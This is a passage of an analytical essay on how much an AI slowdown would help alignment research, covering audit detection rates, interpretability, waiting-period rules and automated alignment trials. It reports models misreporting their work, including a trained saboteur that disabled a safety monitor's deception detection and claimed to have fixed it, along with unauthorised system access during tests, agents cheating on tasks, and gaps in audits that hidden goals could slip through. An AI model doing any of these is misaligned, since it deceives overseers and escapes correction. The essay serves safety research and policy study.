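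The agent succeeded about 37 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and just over 50 percent with the best tools, which did not examine the model's internals. These tools used another AI model to produce a wide variety of prompts. One of them asked the target to write messages that a user might send. In response, a model that flattered only Anthropic's staff wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, revealing what triggered its flattery. Interpretability tools gave mixed results and helped mainly with the easier models.

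These results count against treating interpretability as the one method everything else must wait for. They also fall far short of what is needed to clear a model. With 50 percent detection and the 10 percent false-alarm rate assumed earlier, a clean audit would lower the chance of misalignment from 20 percent to 12 percent. The false-alarm rate has to be assumed because every model in the benchmark had something to find.

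In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur switched off the monitor's ability to detect deception and reported that the monitor was fixed. A human auditor, given two hours and an automated agent's reports and transcripts, classified all five models correctly.

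The auditor estimated a greater than 97 percent chance that each of the three saboteurs was trying to sabotage the company. For the two innocent models the estimate was below 50 percent, but there were some red flags that a real audit would have followed up. Two hours were therefore enough to correctly flag the three saboteurs in the game, but not to clear either innocent model completely.

It was also an easy case, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. Even so, the automated agent exposed only one of them without human help. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the software lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with Anthropic's released model, which misbehaves less than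 any of the five. Here too, better training would have made the same audit more effective.

### Why the error rates are still unknown

Catching all three saboteurs is weak evidence that an audit has a high detection rate. An audit that caught only 37 percent of such models would still catch all three about one time in twenty. To show with 95 percent confidence that the audit catches more than 96 percent, auditors would have to detect 74 misaligned models in a row, or 299 to show that it catches more than 99 percent.

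Researchers could build that many models, but the results might not apply to misalignment that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the method of planting a behaviour mattered a lot. Before being trained not to confess, models that had learned a behaviour from invented documents admitted it in response to about 51 percent of test prompts, compared with about 9 percent for models that had learned it from example conversations. After that training, the models taught from documents were also much easier to audit. If two artificial methods differ this much, the detection rate for planted flaws is a poor guide to how often audits would catch accidental ones.

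Auditors cannot solve this by collecting models that became misaligned naturally, because they know only about the ones that somebody caught. Anthropic's bumpers proposal cites as reassurance that there are essentially no known natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have detected. But a model that evaded every test would not be among the known cases.

An audit's maturity therefore depends on both how accurate it is and whether researchers have measured that accuracy. An audit might already be good enough to clear some models before anyone can prove it, so a slowdown would have to last until researchers had measured its error rates as well as improved them. Alarms depend less on this measurement than clean results do. Other people can read a transcript in which a model disables a safety monitor and judge the evidence for themselves, but they can trust a clean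 result only as far as they trust the method behind it.

Evidence from inside a model falls between the two. A commenter on an essay by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that it could convince others that a model was deceptive. An engineer might accept that a pattern of activations means the model is planning something, but a chief executive who has to cancel a launch, or a rival government, may want to see the model carry out the plan.

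### Smooth averages and sudden steps

Each experiment used different models and a different definition of success, so together they do not show how audits have improved over time. AuditBench does allow tools to be compared on the same models, and the pattern depends on how detailed the comparison is.

A new tool can suddenly make a single hidden behaviour detectable. In one group of models, the agent working without special tools never detected the hidden opposition to AI regulation. With an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded 88 percent of the time. In the same group, though, the oracle beat ordinary conversation on only 8 of the 14 behaviours. Averaged across all results, even the best tools raised the success rate by only about 15 percentage points.

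Each flaw seems to have something like its own threshold, and the average over many flaws rises more gradually. Cotton-Barratt predicts the same pattern for fields with many separate problems. Better audits should reduce takeover risk gradually if it comes from many different flaws, but the average is misleading if the risk comes mostly from one flaw that is especially hard to find. The agent easily detected flattery, which appeared in nearly every reply, but often missed secret loyalties, which appeared only in particular contexts, so the average could rise entirely because of progress on flaws like flattery.

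Audit results could also jump as soon as developers have a better model to do the auditing, even without any advance in interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools reliably produced evidence of a hidden behaviour when tested alone, but did not help the auditing agent find it. The agent would use a good tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, or follow a false lead, or see the hidden behaviour and dismiss it as incidental. A more capable agent might get much more out of the same tools.

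Advances in AI can also make audits worse. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors who rely on what models write therefore have less evidence than they did with earlier models, even if their methods are just as good.

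Besides giving researchers more months, a slowdown therefore lets them keep more of the progress they make in each one. The fixed percentages in the arithmetic leave out this second benefit. Suppose research raises an audit's detection rate by ten percentage points a year, while each year's new models lower it by eight. At the normal pace, the audit gains two points a year and takes 18 years to go from 60 to 96 percent. If capabilities stood still, it would take less than four years. These rates are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

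### Warnings that did not prevent incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests.

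Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models.

Anthropic had therefore identified these tendencies but failed to remove or contain them. It would have learned little more from an audit with a 99 percent detection rate. For problems like these, extra time is useful for repairing models and securing the environments they run in, and both can be done before audits mature. However, the incidents provide no evidence about well-hidden goals, because goals that an audit missed would not appear in the system cards.

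Outsiders have so far had limited means of checking a developer's conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that covers misalignment in high-stakes settings. The reviewers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) worked only from the report itself and call their assessment relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but redacted nothing. It has since begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. Amodei wants every frontier developer to admit such evaluators, who would examine both the training process and the finished models. This might make more people willing to act on audits, though it would not improve the audits themselves.

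### Amodei's forecast and Nanda's doubt

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan that would have a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including deception and a desire for power. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). Anthropic also aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

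These are very different standards. An audit that detected 60 percent of problems would detect most of them and be useful for raising alarms, but it would be far from enough to clear a model in the example above. Amodei describes the returns in both ways. He writes that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, because every advance makes problems easier to find. He also writes that a one- or two-year lead over China could make the difference between a scan that essentially works when transformative AI arrives and one that does not. Both can be true if the advances reduce risk steadily and the scan becomes good enough to rely on only near the end.

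Nanda replied soon afterwards in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He once agreed that looking inside models was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer does. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can fake its words much more easily than its thoughts. Nanda accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thinks people hold them to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. The available tools make errors even when a model is not trying to hide anything.

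His most important objection is that proving a model contains no mechanism for deception is much harder than finding evidence of one, because researchers who find nothing may have missed it. Amodei himself reported that Anthropic had identified more than 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model by 2025, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

One commenter on Nanda's essay suggests a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another commenter replies that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models they are meant to explain. The proposal would give interpretability a very high threshold, because a model missing half of its workings would be useless.

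Nanda is less pessimistic about early use than the title of his essay suggests. He doubts that any method will produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, tentatively defining high reliability as a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. For the powerful systems that come before it, he wants a portfolio of imperfect defences that includes interpretability, because its errors may differ from those of other methods. He also admits that he cannot predict what thousands of AI researchers might achieve. So he and Amodei could agree that audits will help with the next few generations of models, but they disagree about whether audits will ever be good enough to clear a far more capable one as safe.

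Both men's teams have since moved towards practical uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that their team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models to problems where they could measure progress. Nanda gave one reason in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025): when Anthropic studied whether a Claude model knew it was being tested, a simple method of adjusting its activations had worked better than more complex ones.

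Anthropic's own team made a similar change over the following year. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to fully understand how models work, but now gave more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Amodei still considers interpretability central. In November, he wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. In 2025, he thought it was too early for the law to require scans of models. He now wants legislation to cover testing and auditing, though those include much more than interpretability.

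The ambitious approach still has supporters. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that models are hopelessly tangled. Much of that evidence came from an old image-recognition model in which almost none of the last-layer neurons made sense. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis, but thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

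If that is right, researchers could study a model's neurons directly and skip the difficult step of untangling them, which might make Amodei's scan possible years sooner. Shone and Dunlap's results give this some support. Individual neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and they generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search. But they usually did worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Understanding each neuron also would not by itself rule out a hidden goal that arises from thousands of them acting together.

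The turn to practical work also affects how much a slowdown would help. Projects that produce results within 6 to 18 months suit a slowdown of a year or two, and they should make its early months more productive. But if clearing a very capable model requires fully understanding it, which both teams have made a lower priority, the turn to practical work may delay reaching the maturity threshold. A research team that could count on ten years would have good reason to give full understanding a higher priority.

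## How much research a month of slowdown contains

An announced month of slowdown may give alignment researchers a full extra month or only a day or two, depending on what the company has stopped doing. How much they achieve in that time also varies, because AI systems now do a growing share of the work. Roughly,

effective research time gained = (months of delay achieved) × (research done per month ÷ reference rate).

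If a company announces a six-month slowdown that delays dangerous systems by three months, and its researchers work at four times the reference rate, it gains 12 months of effective research time. A returns curve plotted against announced months can therefore look quite different from one plotted against effective research time.

### Delay announced and delay achieved

Delaying a training run can delay dangerous capabilities by much less time. Anthropic's next run will start at least six weeks late, but Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. Researchers keep finding better training methods while they wait, and they can use all of them once the run begins. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls the result an "algorithmic overhang", and so prefers to let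 training continue and delay the use of the finished model.

Amodei wants similar legislation, which would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models until 60 to 90 days after training it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The AI Futures Project modelled both, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

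| Measure | Milestone | Delay to the milestone | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts 6 weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
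| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A 14-day wait for every new model delays AI more than a one-time six-week postponement because the waits add up. The total delay from these waits is longer for later milestones, since companies have to build more models to reach them.

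A simple formula shows what each wait costs. Let v_new be the speed at which a company could do research with its new model, v_old the speed with the previous one, and w the length of the wait. If the wait ends before the company finishes its next model, then

delay per model = w × (1 − v_old / v_new).

A 60-day wait for a new model delays research by only six days if the previous model works 90 percent as fast, and by 30 days if it works half as fast. Gould and Bostock give the same reason for their modest result, that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. By this formula, a total delay of 126 days would require 21 models at six days each, or about four at 30 days each.

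*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finishes training. A longer wait has a larger effect because the permitted models are further behind the newest ones.

All the figures in the table are uncertain, and some of the assumptions behind them are generous. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies could use smaller improvements immediately. Even under the generous assumptions, the delay is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, as Gould and Bostock point out. Häggström, who considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate, supposes that six more generations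 of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would delay progress by 84 days even if all research stopped during each wait.

These delays are also small compared with the uncertainty about when the milestones would arrive anyway. In ronbodkin's (2026) model in *AI Takeoff*, AI systems are slow to learn to judge whether a promising experimental result has real value, and AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029. If this judgement improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the same model gives June 2027. Changing that assumption alone moves the date by 20 months, at least four times the delay that Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day wait.

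### What researchers can use during the delay

Two rules that cause the same delay can leave alignment researchers with very different resources. Anthropic's 14-day rule bars the use of a new model only for research that aims to improve AI capabilities, so the company's alignment researchers can use the model immediately. annawang's proposal would let a company's staff use a new model only for safety testing until the wait was over, so alignment researchers could test it but would have to do the rest of their work with an older model.

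The amount of research done in a month also depends on computing power. Lifland and colleagues suggest that one way to enforce a temporary pause is to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A company's own alignment team would then be unable to run experiments, although outside researchers could still pay to use the models. The group sees such a pause as a stopgap. A later option would reserve perhaps 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, with nearly all the code and results published. A company that had been using 5 percent for safety research would then have five times as much computing power for it each month. Whether the research would also progress five times as fast depends on how many good experiments the researchers can think of.

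### Better assistants and straighter curves

The best available measurement of how much AI speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, mainly to avoid helping other developers.

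METR's figure is about capabilities. If alignment research has also doubled in speed, a month of slowdown now contains two months of research at the old rate. But a month without a slowdown also brings dangerous systems closer by two months of progress at the old rate. Doubling the speed of both fields leaves their relative positions unchanged. Alignment gains on capabilities only if AI speeds it up more, or if a rule slows capabilities research but not alignment research.

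Faster assistants do not speed up research by the same factor if other work holds it back. Kwa works through the case of programming, using assumptions that some colleagues at METR dispute. If a researcher originally spent half their time on other tasks that cannot be sped up, and each project needs both kinds of work, even instant programming can at most double the researcher's output.

AI labour also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose research has the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt expects for a field with many separate problems. Then progress is K(t) = a · ln E(t), where E is the total effort so far and a is a constant. If effort grows exponentially, so that E(t) = E₀ · e^(gt), this becomes

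K(t) = a · ln E₀ + a · g · t,

which is a straight line, so each month brings the same progress, a · g.

A pause can bring back diminishing returns. If a field has accumulated 100 units of effort and its assistants add 50 a month, a pause that freezes them at this level doubles the total after 2 months. The next three doublings are complete 6, 14 and 30 months into the pause. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling produces the same amount of progress, so half of the progress made in 30 months comes in the first 6. If total effort had kept growing at its initial rate of 50 percent a month, compounded continuously, all four doublings would have taken less than 6 months.

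The problems are equally hard in both cases. An observer who measured steady progress before a pause might therefore expect a 30-month pause to deliver five times as much progress as a six-month one, but it would deliver only twice as much. Companies could soften the effect by running more copies of the frozen models or giving them better tools. A slowdown that lets the assistants improve gradually would fall in between, but better assistants usually mean that dangerous systems are closer.

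### Two trials of automated research

Researchers have started to measure what AI can do for alignment. In one trial, Anthropic set a problem in which a weak model has to train a stronger one, much as people may have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovers. It is 0 if the stronger model does no better than the weak one and 1 if it reaches its full ability.

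Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours of research, and reached 0.97. The Decoder reports that each copy was given a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The copies shared a forum and could submit their methods to a server for scoring. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

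Anthropic plotted the score against the number of research hours, which gives a measured returns curve for one small problem. On average, 100 hours of AI research raised the score by about 9 percentage points. But the score cannot exceed 1, so any such curve has to flatten near the top, and that flattening doesn't show whether researchers run out of ideas in alignment as a whole.

The trial also shows how research progress can fail to reduce risk. The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production. The student was a small model with about 4 billion parameters, and a method that agents tuned to score well on it may not work elsewhere. The agents also cheated on their task in ways that Anthropic's researchers did not anticipate. If a slowdown produced thousands of such results, measured progress would rise steeply while takeover risk barely changed.

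*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a second trial, on more practical problems. Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks can already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, four agents first surveyed earlier research, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, stopping sooner if they were no longer making progress. In each round, an agent proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and posted its results for the others to see.

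The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour and largely preserved the models' other abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are better evidence of lasting value than those of the first trial, though the models were far smaller than the ones companies sell.

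The agents outperformed 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Five agents working for 48 hours have 240 hours between them, so the comparison doesn't establish that an agent is better per hour. For a slowdown, though, calendar time matters more, and two days is a very short time to develop a new safety method. Starting the agents from the humans' ideas did not improve their results.

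If AI can find fixes for measurable failures in days, a slowdown may deliver much of the benefit of such fixes in its first few weeks, which makes the early part of the returns curve steeper. These fixes alone would then be a weaker reason for a slowdown of three or six months, because companies could make many of them within their normal schedules. The remaining months would have to be justified by progress on problems that no benchmark measures.

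### Research that people cannot easily grade

Agents in both trials could see a score after each attempt, which isn't possible in much of alignment research. Nobody can look up whether a new account of what it means for an AI system to have goals is correct, or whether an argument that a model is safe has overlooked something. In its announcement of the second trial, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

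This is a problem for the plan that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines. Under the plan, people and many copies of one AI system work out how to align its slightly more capable successor, then estimate the probability that the successor is not scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. If the estimate is good enough, the successor helps to align the next system, and people hand over more of the research at each step. The plan assumes that the first system isn't scheming and that each successor is close enough in ability for its predecessor to do the necessary research.

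An error at one step can affect all the later ones. If each handover has a 5 percent chance of letting a serious mistake through, the chance of at least one getting through in ten handovers is about 40 percent. On tasks that people are bad at judging, the mistakes may go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument about this danger as a reason for choosing problems where a benchmark can show whether a fix works.

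People could check the work more carefully, but then their own speed limits the research. If human checking makes up a quarter of alignment research and the assistants do everything else ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about three times as fast, and a three-month slowdown contains about nine months of research. It would contain 30 if the assistants could do the checking equally well and ten times as fast. Even infinitely fast assistants could not raise the total above 12 months if people still had to do the checking.

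Someone who expects brilliant AI assistants can therefore still want a long slowdown, because people need calendar time to understand what the assistants produce. The same bottleneck may also slow capabilities research, as it does in ronbodkin's model, but probably less severely, because a company can find out whether a product works by selling it, while alignment researchers need to know whether a system is safe before it has the chance to take over.

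Optimists can reply that people may learn to supervise this kind of research too. Anthropic argues that a general solution to the weak-teacher problem would let AI researchers move on to problems whose results nobody can score. If so, the labour has a threshold as well as the methods. Research that depends on human checking would progress slowly until people could trust their assistants' judgement, then speed up suddenly.

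### What happened in mathematics

Such a change has just happened in mathematics. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. Counterexamples, which are often easier to find than proofs, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

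Mathematicians had much better AI assistants, but they had no extra time and the problems were no easier. If a pause had frozen AI at an earlier level, mathematicians working at their average pace since 1992 would have needed more than 30 years to resolve 32 of the problems. Nobody could have predicted this threshold from a curve of progress against months of human work.

Using the same assistants is not enough reason to expect the same results in alignment as in mathematics. Computers can check proofs written in Lean, so an AI system can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail without taking up anyone's time. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as Leech and colleagues note about OpenAI's results. OpenAI withdrew three of those 372 results within days and repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at this level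 of mathematics.

Almost all the difficulty in alignment is in stating precisely what to prove, which a computer cannot do for mathematicians. Researchers have no agreed, precise definition of what it means for a system to reliably pursue what its developers intend in every situation it might meet, so they have no theorem to prove. Experiments provide weaker evidence than a proof would, because a model can pass every test researchers think of and still fail in a situation they did not imagine.

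A theorem stays proved, as djbinder observes, so others can build on it indefinitely. But a finding about how to train one model may not hold for the next, as the DeepMind team found when their factual model learned to write poetry. Part of each month of alignment research therefore goes to repeating earlier work for new systems. A pause would reduce this repetition, which would partly make up for freezing the assistants.

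Some parts of alignment resemble mathematics in that researchers can check their results. They can score a method for making a model more honest, or plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether an audit finds it. Better AI could bring sudden progress on these parts. If the other parts remain hard to check, they would advance slowly, and takeover risk would depend mostly on them.

### Would a pause in 2023 have helped?

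Researchers also need models worth studying, and Amodei thinks those of 2023 were too weak to learn much from. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

The experiments of the past two years support this. Schoen and colleagues could study covert actions, and find that training might teach models to recognise tests, only because the models could already act covertly and recognise tests. Vaid needed agents that could read one another's work and copy a teammate's cheating. Researchers in 2023 could have imagined these problems, but they would have had to guess which would appear and in what form.

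The argument is much weaker for theoretical work. Someone who started one of Soares's serial chunks in 2023 would be three years further along, whether or not the models of the time were interesting. More time might also have let governments prepare for a later slowdown, or let companies agree on safety standards while they had less money at stake. Amodei's question about what researchers would have done with the time does not cover these uses.

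People could also repeat the argument indefinitely. In 2028, a company might say that the models of 2026 were too primitive for researchers to learn much from them about the systems it is about to build. The company might be right, because researchers probably do learn something from each generation of models that they could not have learned from the one before. The argument alone therefore cannot show that late 2026 is the right time. Anyone who uses it to defend that date also has to argue that researchers can now study enough of what matters.

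Researchers also can't wait for ideal models to study. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the period when models are capable enough to be informative but too weak to cause a catastrophe may be short. A slowdown during that period would lengthen it, whereas a slowdown in 2023 could have done so only if it had also changed how fast AI developed later.

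### Spending a lead early or late

A company that is a few months ahead of its rivals can use up its lead only once, so it has to choose when. There is a good case for waiting until AI can automate most AI research, including safety research. By then, AI can do far more research in a month, and researchers can study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. If the risk before that point is fairly low, an earlier pause would use up the lead on months that produce less useful research.

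*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a similar argument about time in general, that most of the useful safety work might take place during a slow takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it), because researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems. Governments also tend to regulate in response to events, so they may make better use of time once such systems exist. Bostrom's advice to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause rests on much the same idea.

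The difference can be very large if the assistants improve quickly. Suppose the output of the field that does 50 units of work a month grows by 50 percent a month, compounded continuously, until dangerous systems arrive in six months. A 30-month pause today would add 1,500 units. Just before the dangerous systems arrive, the assistants would be doing about 1,000 units a month, so a six-week pause would add as much. The advantage is smaller with slower growth. If output only doubled over those six months, a pause at the end would have to last 15 months to match the 30-month pause today.

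But this calculation treats all units of work as interchangeable. If some research steps must follow one another, or if people have to check every result, six weeks of very fast assistants may not replace 30 months. A company that waits also has to recognise the right moment and stop. If its AI's research output doubles every six weeks, noticing a month late could take it well past the point where it meant to pause. Competition makes overshooting more likely, because AI becomes most useful for getting further ahead at the same time as it becomes most useful for safety research.

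An early slowdown may shrink American companies' lead over Chinese ones less than expected. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese companies too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. A leader that slows down loses less of its lead if its rivals depend heavily on copying it. A company with a long lead can also pause both before and after its AI automates research without losing its lead.

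Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want a pause as soon as possible, although they accept that more capable AI can do more safety research. They expect AI that fully automates AI research to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they think companies are not on track to align it. Lifland thinks an early pause would also signal to China that the United States is serious and give the two governments time to negotiate a longer slowdown. If the negotiations succeeded, the first few months of the pause would have been worthwhile even if researchers had learned nothing in them. If they failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want American companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

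## Why three months and ten years of slowdown are valued so differently

Most people who have judged how much a slowdown would help have considered only one or two lengths. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague at the AI Futures Project, discussed both short and long slowdowns in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded to an earlier essay by Amodei with an imagined case favourable to Anthropic, in which the company had a three-month lead and could build powerful AI a little more carefully.

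| Who and when | Extra time | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | A three-month lead | Takeover risk would still be perhaps 20 percent |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Three months | Obviously too short to solve alignment |
| Amodei, September 2026 | One or two years | Could greatly reduce the risk |
| Carlsmith, March 2026 | The first few years | The most valuable years for alignment research |
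| Scher and colleagues, late 2025 | Five years | Might reduce risk substantially, might not be enough |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Ten years | Probably too short if only humans do the research |
| Lifland, December 2026 | Many years | Needed to make the risk very small |

Amodei estimates how much the risk would fall, Greenblatt estimates how much would remain, and Kokotajlo judges whether researchers would have solved the problem, so comparing their answers directly can give absurd results. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments carried out his team's plan for a decade-long slowdown. Greenblatt's figure for three months is 20 percent, so combining the two would imply that the other nine and three-quarter years reduce the risk by only 5 points. But Kokotajlo also thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under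 current conditions, so by his own estimates the plan cuts the risk by at least 35 points.

Ten years is forty times as long as three months. If the 35-point drop in risk came entirely from the extra time and were spread evenly, each three months would lower the risk by about 0.9 points. If Kokotajlo expected the first three months to lower it by 3 points, the returns would be concentrated at the start, whereas if he expected only 0.1 points, most of the returns would come later. Either way, the risk would still be close to 50 percent after three months, so his remark that three months is too short is consistent with both patterns.

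### How Amodei and Lifland could share a curve

Amodei and Lifland seem to disagree about how much a year or two would achieve, but "greatly reduce" and "very small" are different targets. If research halves takeover risk every h years, the time it takes to bring the risk from R(0) down to a target ρ is

time = h · log₂(R(0) / ρ).

The table assumes that the risk starts at 40 percent and halves every year. Two of its rows use Carlsmith's rule that delay is worthwhile only while it lowers the risk faster than some threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year.

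| Aim | Slowdown needed |
|---|---|
| Halve the risk | 1 year |
| Bring the risk down to 10 percent | 2 years |
| Continue until another year would save less than 1 point | 4.3 years |
| Bring the risk down to 1 percent | 5.3 years |
| Continue until another year would save less than 0.1 points | 7.6 years |
| Bring the risk down to 0.1 percent | 8.6 years |

Returns diminish along the whole curve. The first year cuts the risk by 20 percentage points and the sixth by 0.6. Two years remove three-quarters of the risk, which surely counts as a great reduction, but getting it down to 1 percent takes more than three years beyond that. Amodei's September claim and Lifland's reply could both be true, so their dispute is not evidence of a threshold.

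Carlsmith and the people who want the longest slowdowns also aim for different levels of safety, so they could agree on how much alignment research gains from extra time and still disagree about how long to wait. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would keep restrictions in place until somebody can prove that AI is safe or nearly everyone agrees that it is, because other existential risks accumulate during the wait.

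Lifland thinks there is a real disagreement. In November, Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and said little about international agreements. Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei expects a slowdown within the United States to be enough, and such a slowdown can hardly last longer than the American lead over China. But they could be disagreeing about how quickly research reduces the risk. If research halved the risk every three months, the risk would fall from 40 to 1 percent in 16 months.

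Lifland also wants researchers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence before anyone builds it. Meeting that standard requires both low risk and evidence that the risk is low. Researchers might make the risk very small within two years but need several more years to show that they had.

### The ten years in AI 2040

The best-developed case for a long slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action. The United States and China agree to ban rapid, automated improvement of AI, make companies publish their research, and check each other's data centres, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead.

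During those ten years, AI development continues at a slower pace until the mid-2030s, when the two countries pause it at systems that outperform top human experts. They use those systems widely, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the alignment work would happen in several stages. Developers would first build strong controls, with separately trained AI systems watching one another and teams of people trying to defeat the controls. They would then use interpretability, better data and new training methods to make expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation. Vast numbers of these systems would do alignment research, and the developers would use the results to build systems that people can understand thoroughly or prove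 safe.

Kokotajlo expects this to take years partly because developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess, and may have to restart some training with a different design. Suppose there are six dangerous steps, each with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if developers rush it and a 3 percent chance if they stop for four months first. Rushing all six gives a 62 percent chance of catastrophe, and stopping before all six gives 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but they are close to Kokotajlo's own estimates. The first stop lowers the risk by about 5 points and the sixth by about 10, so each stop helps slightly more than the one before, but a company that stops only once still reduces the risk.

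The stage at which AI takes over the research is more like a threshold, because the enormous research workforce Kokotajlo describes is not available until developers can trust those systems. He calls alignment probably solvable if governments carry out the plan really well, but he does not expect them to. The plan puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

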